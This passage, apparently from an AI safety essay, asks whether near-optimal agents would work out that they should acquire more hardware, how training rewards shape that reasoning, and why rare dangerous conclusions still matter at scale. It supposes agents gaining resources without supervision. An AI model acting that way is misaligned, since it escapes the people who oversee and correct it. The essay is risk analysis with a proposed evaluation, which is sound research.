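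The cost of computation would probably not stop a near-optimal agent from working out the implication. Using 50,000 tokens to do so would cost $2 at the worked example's price, and a goal of unlimited scope could make the result worth far more. Working it out may also take several steps, none of which would change the agent's plans by itself. An agent that judged the value of each step separately would then never start, just as it would never check the second supplier, but a near-optimal agent would consider the value of the whole sequence.

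Whether an agent will reason about how to get more hardware depends on what it is near-optimal at. If training rewards winning the current game and penalizes token use, such reasoning lowers the reward, and training should tend to remove it. If training includes long projects in which extra resources help, the same pressure would encourage it.

An agent that follows habits might never reach an implication, even when it has more than enough computation to work it out. It might also reach one without any calculation, because language models learn from the large amount of text people have written about AI systems that seek resources. Poor use of computation is therefore not a dependable safeguard, and neither is randomness. If an agent drew a dangerous conclusion in only 1% of runs, the measure in *The Hot Mess of AI* would count most of that error as variance, but a company that ran the agent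 a million times would still have about 10,000 runs with that conclusion.

Arguments from goals are hardest to assess if agents are efficient on familiar tasks but act from habit on unfamiliar ones. Many of these arguments concern situations that are rare in training, such as an agent's first real opportunity to gain resources without supervision. Even if an agent judges well when to stop thinking on programming tasks, that would be weak evidence about whether it would work through the implications of its goals in such a situation. Researchers could get better evidence by giving agents unfamiliar tasks in which finding the best plan requires following a long chain of implications, and recording how often the agents do so unprompted.
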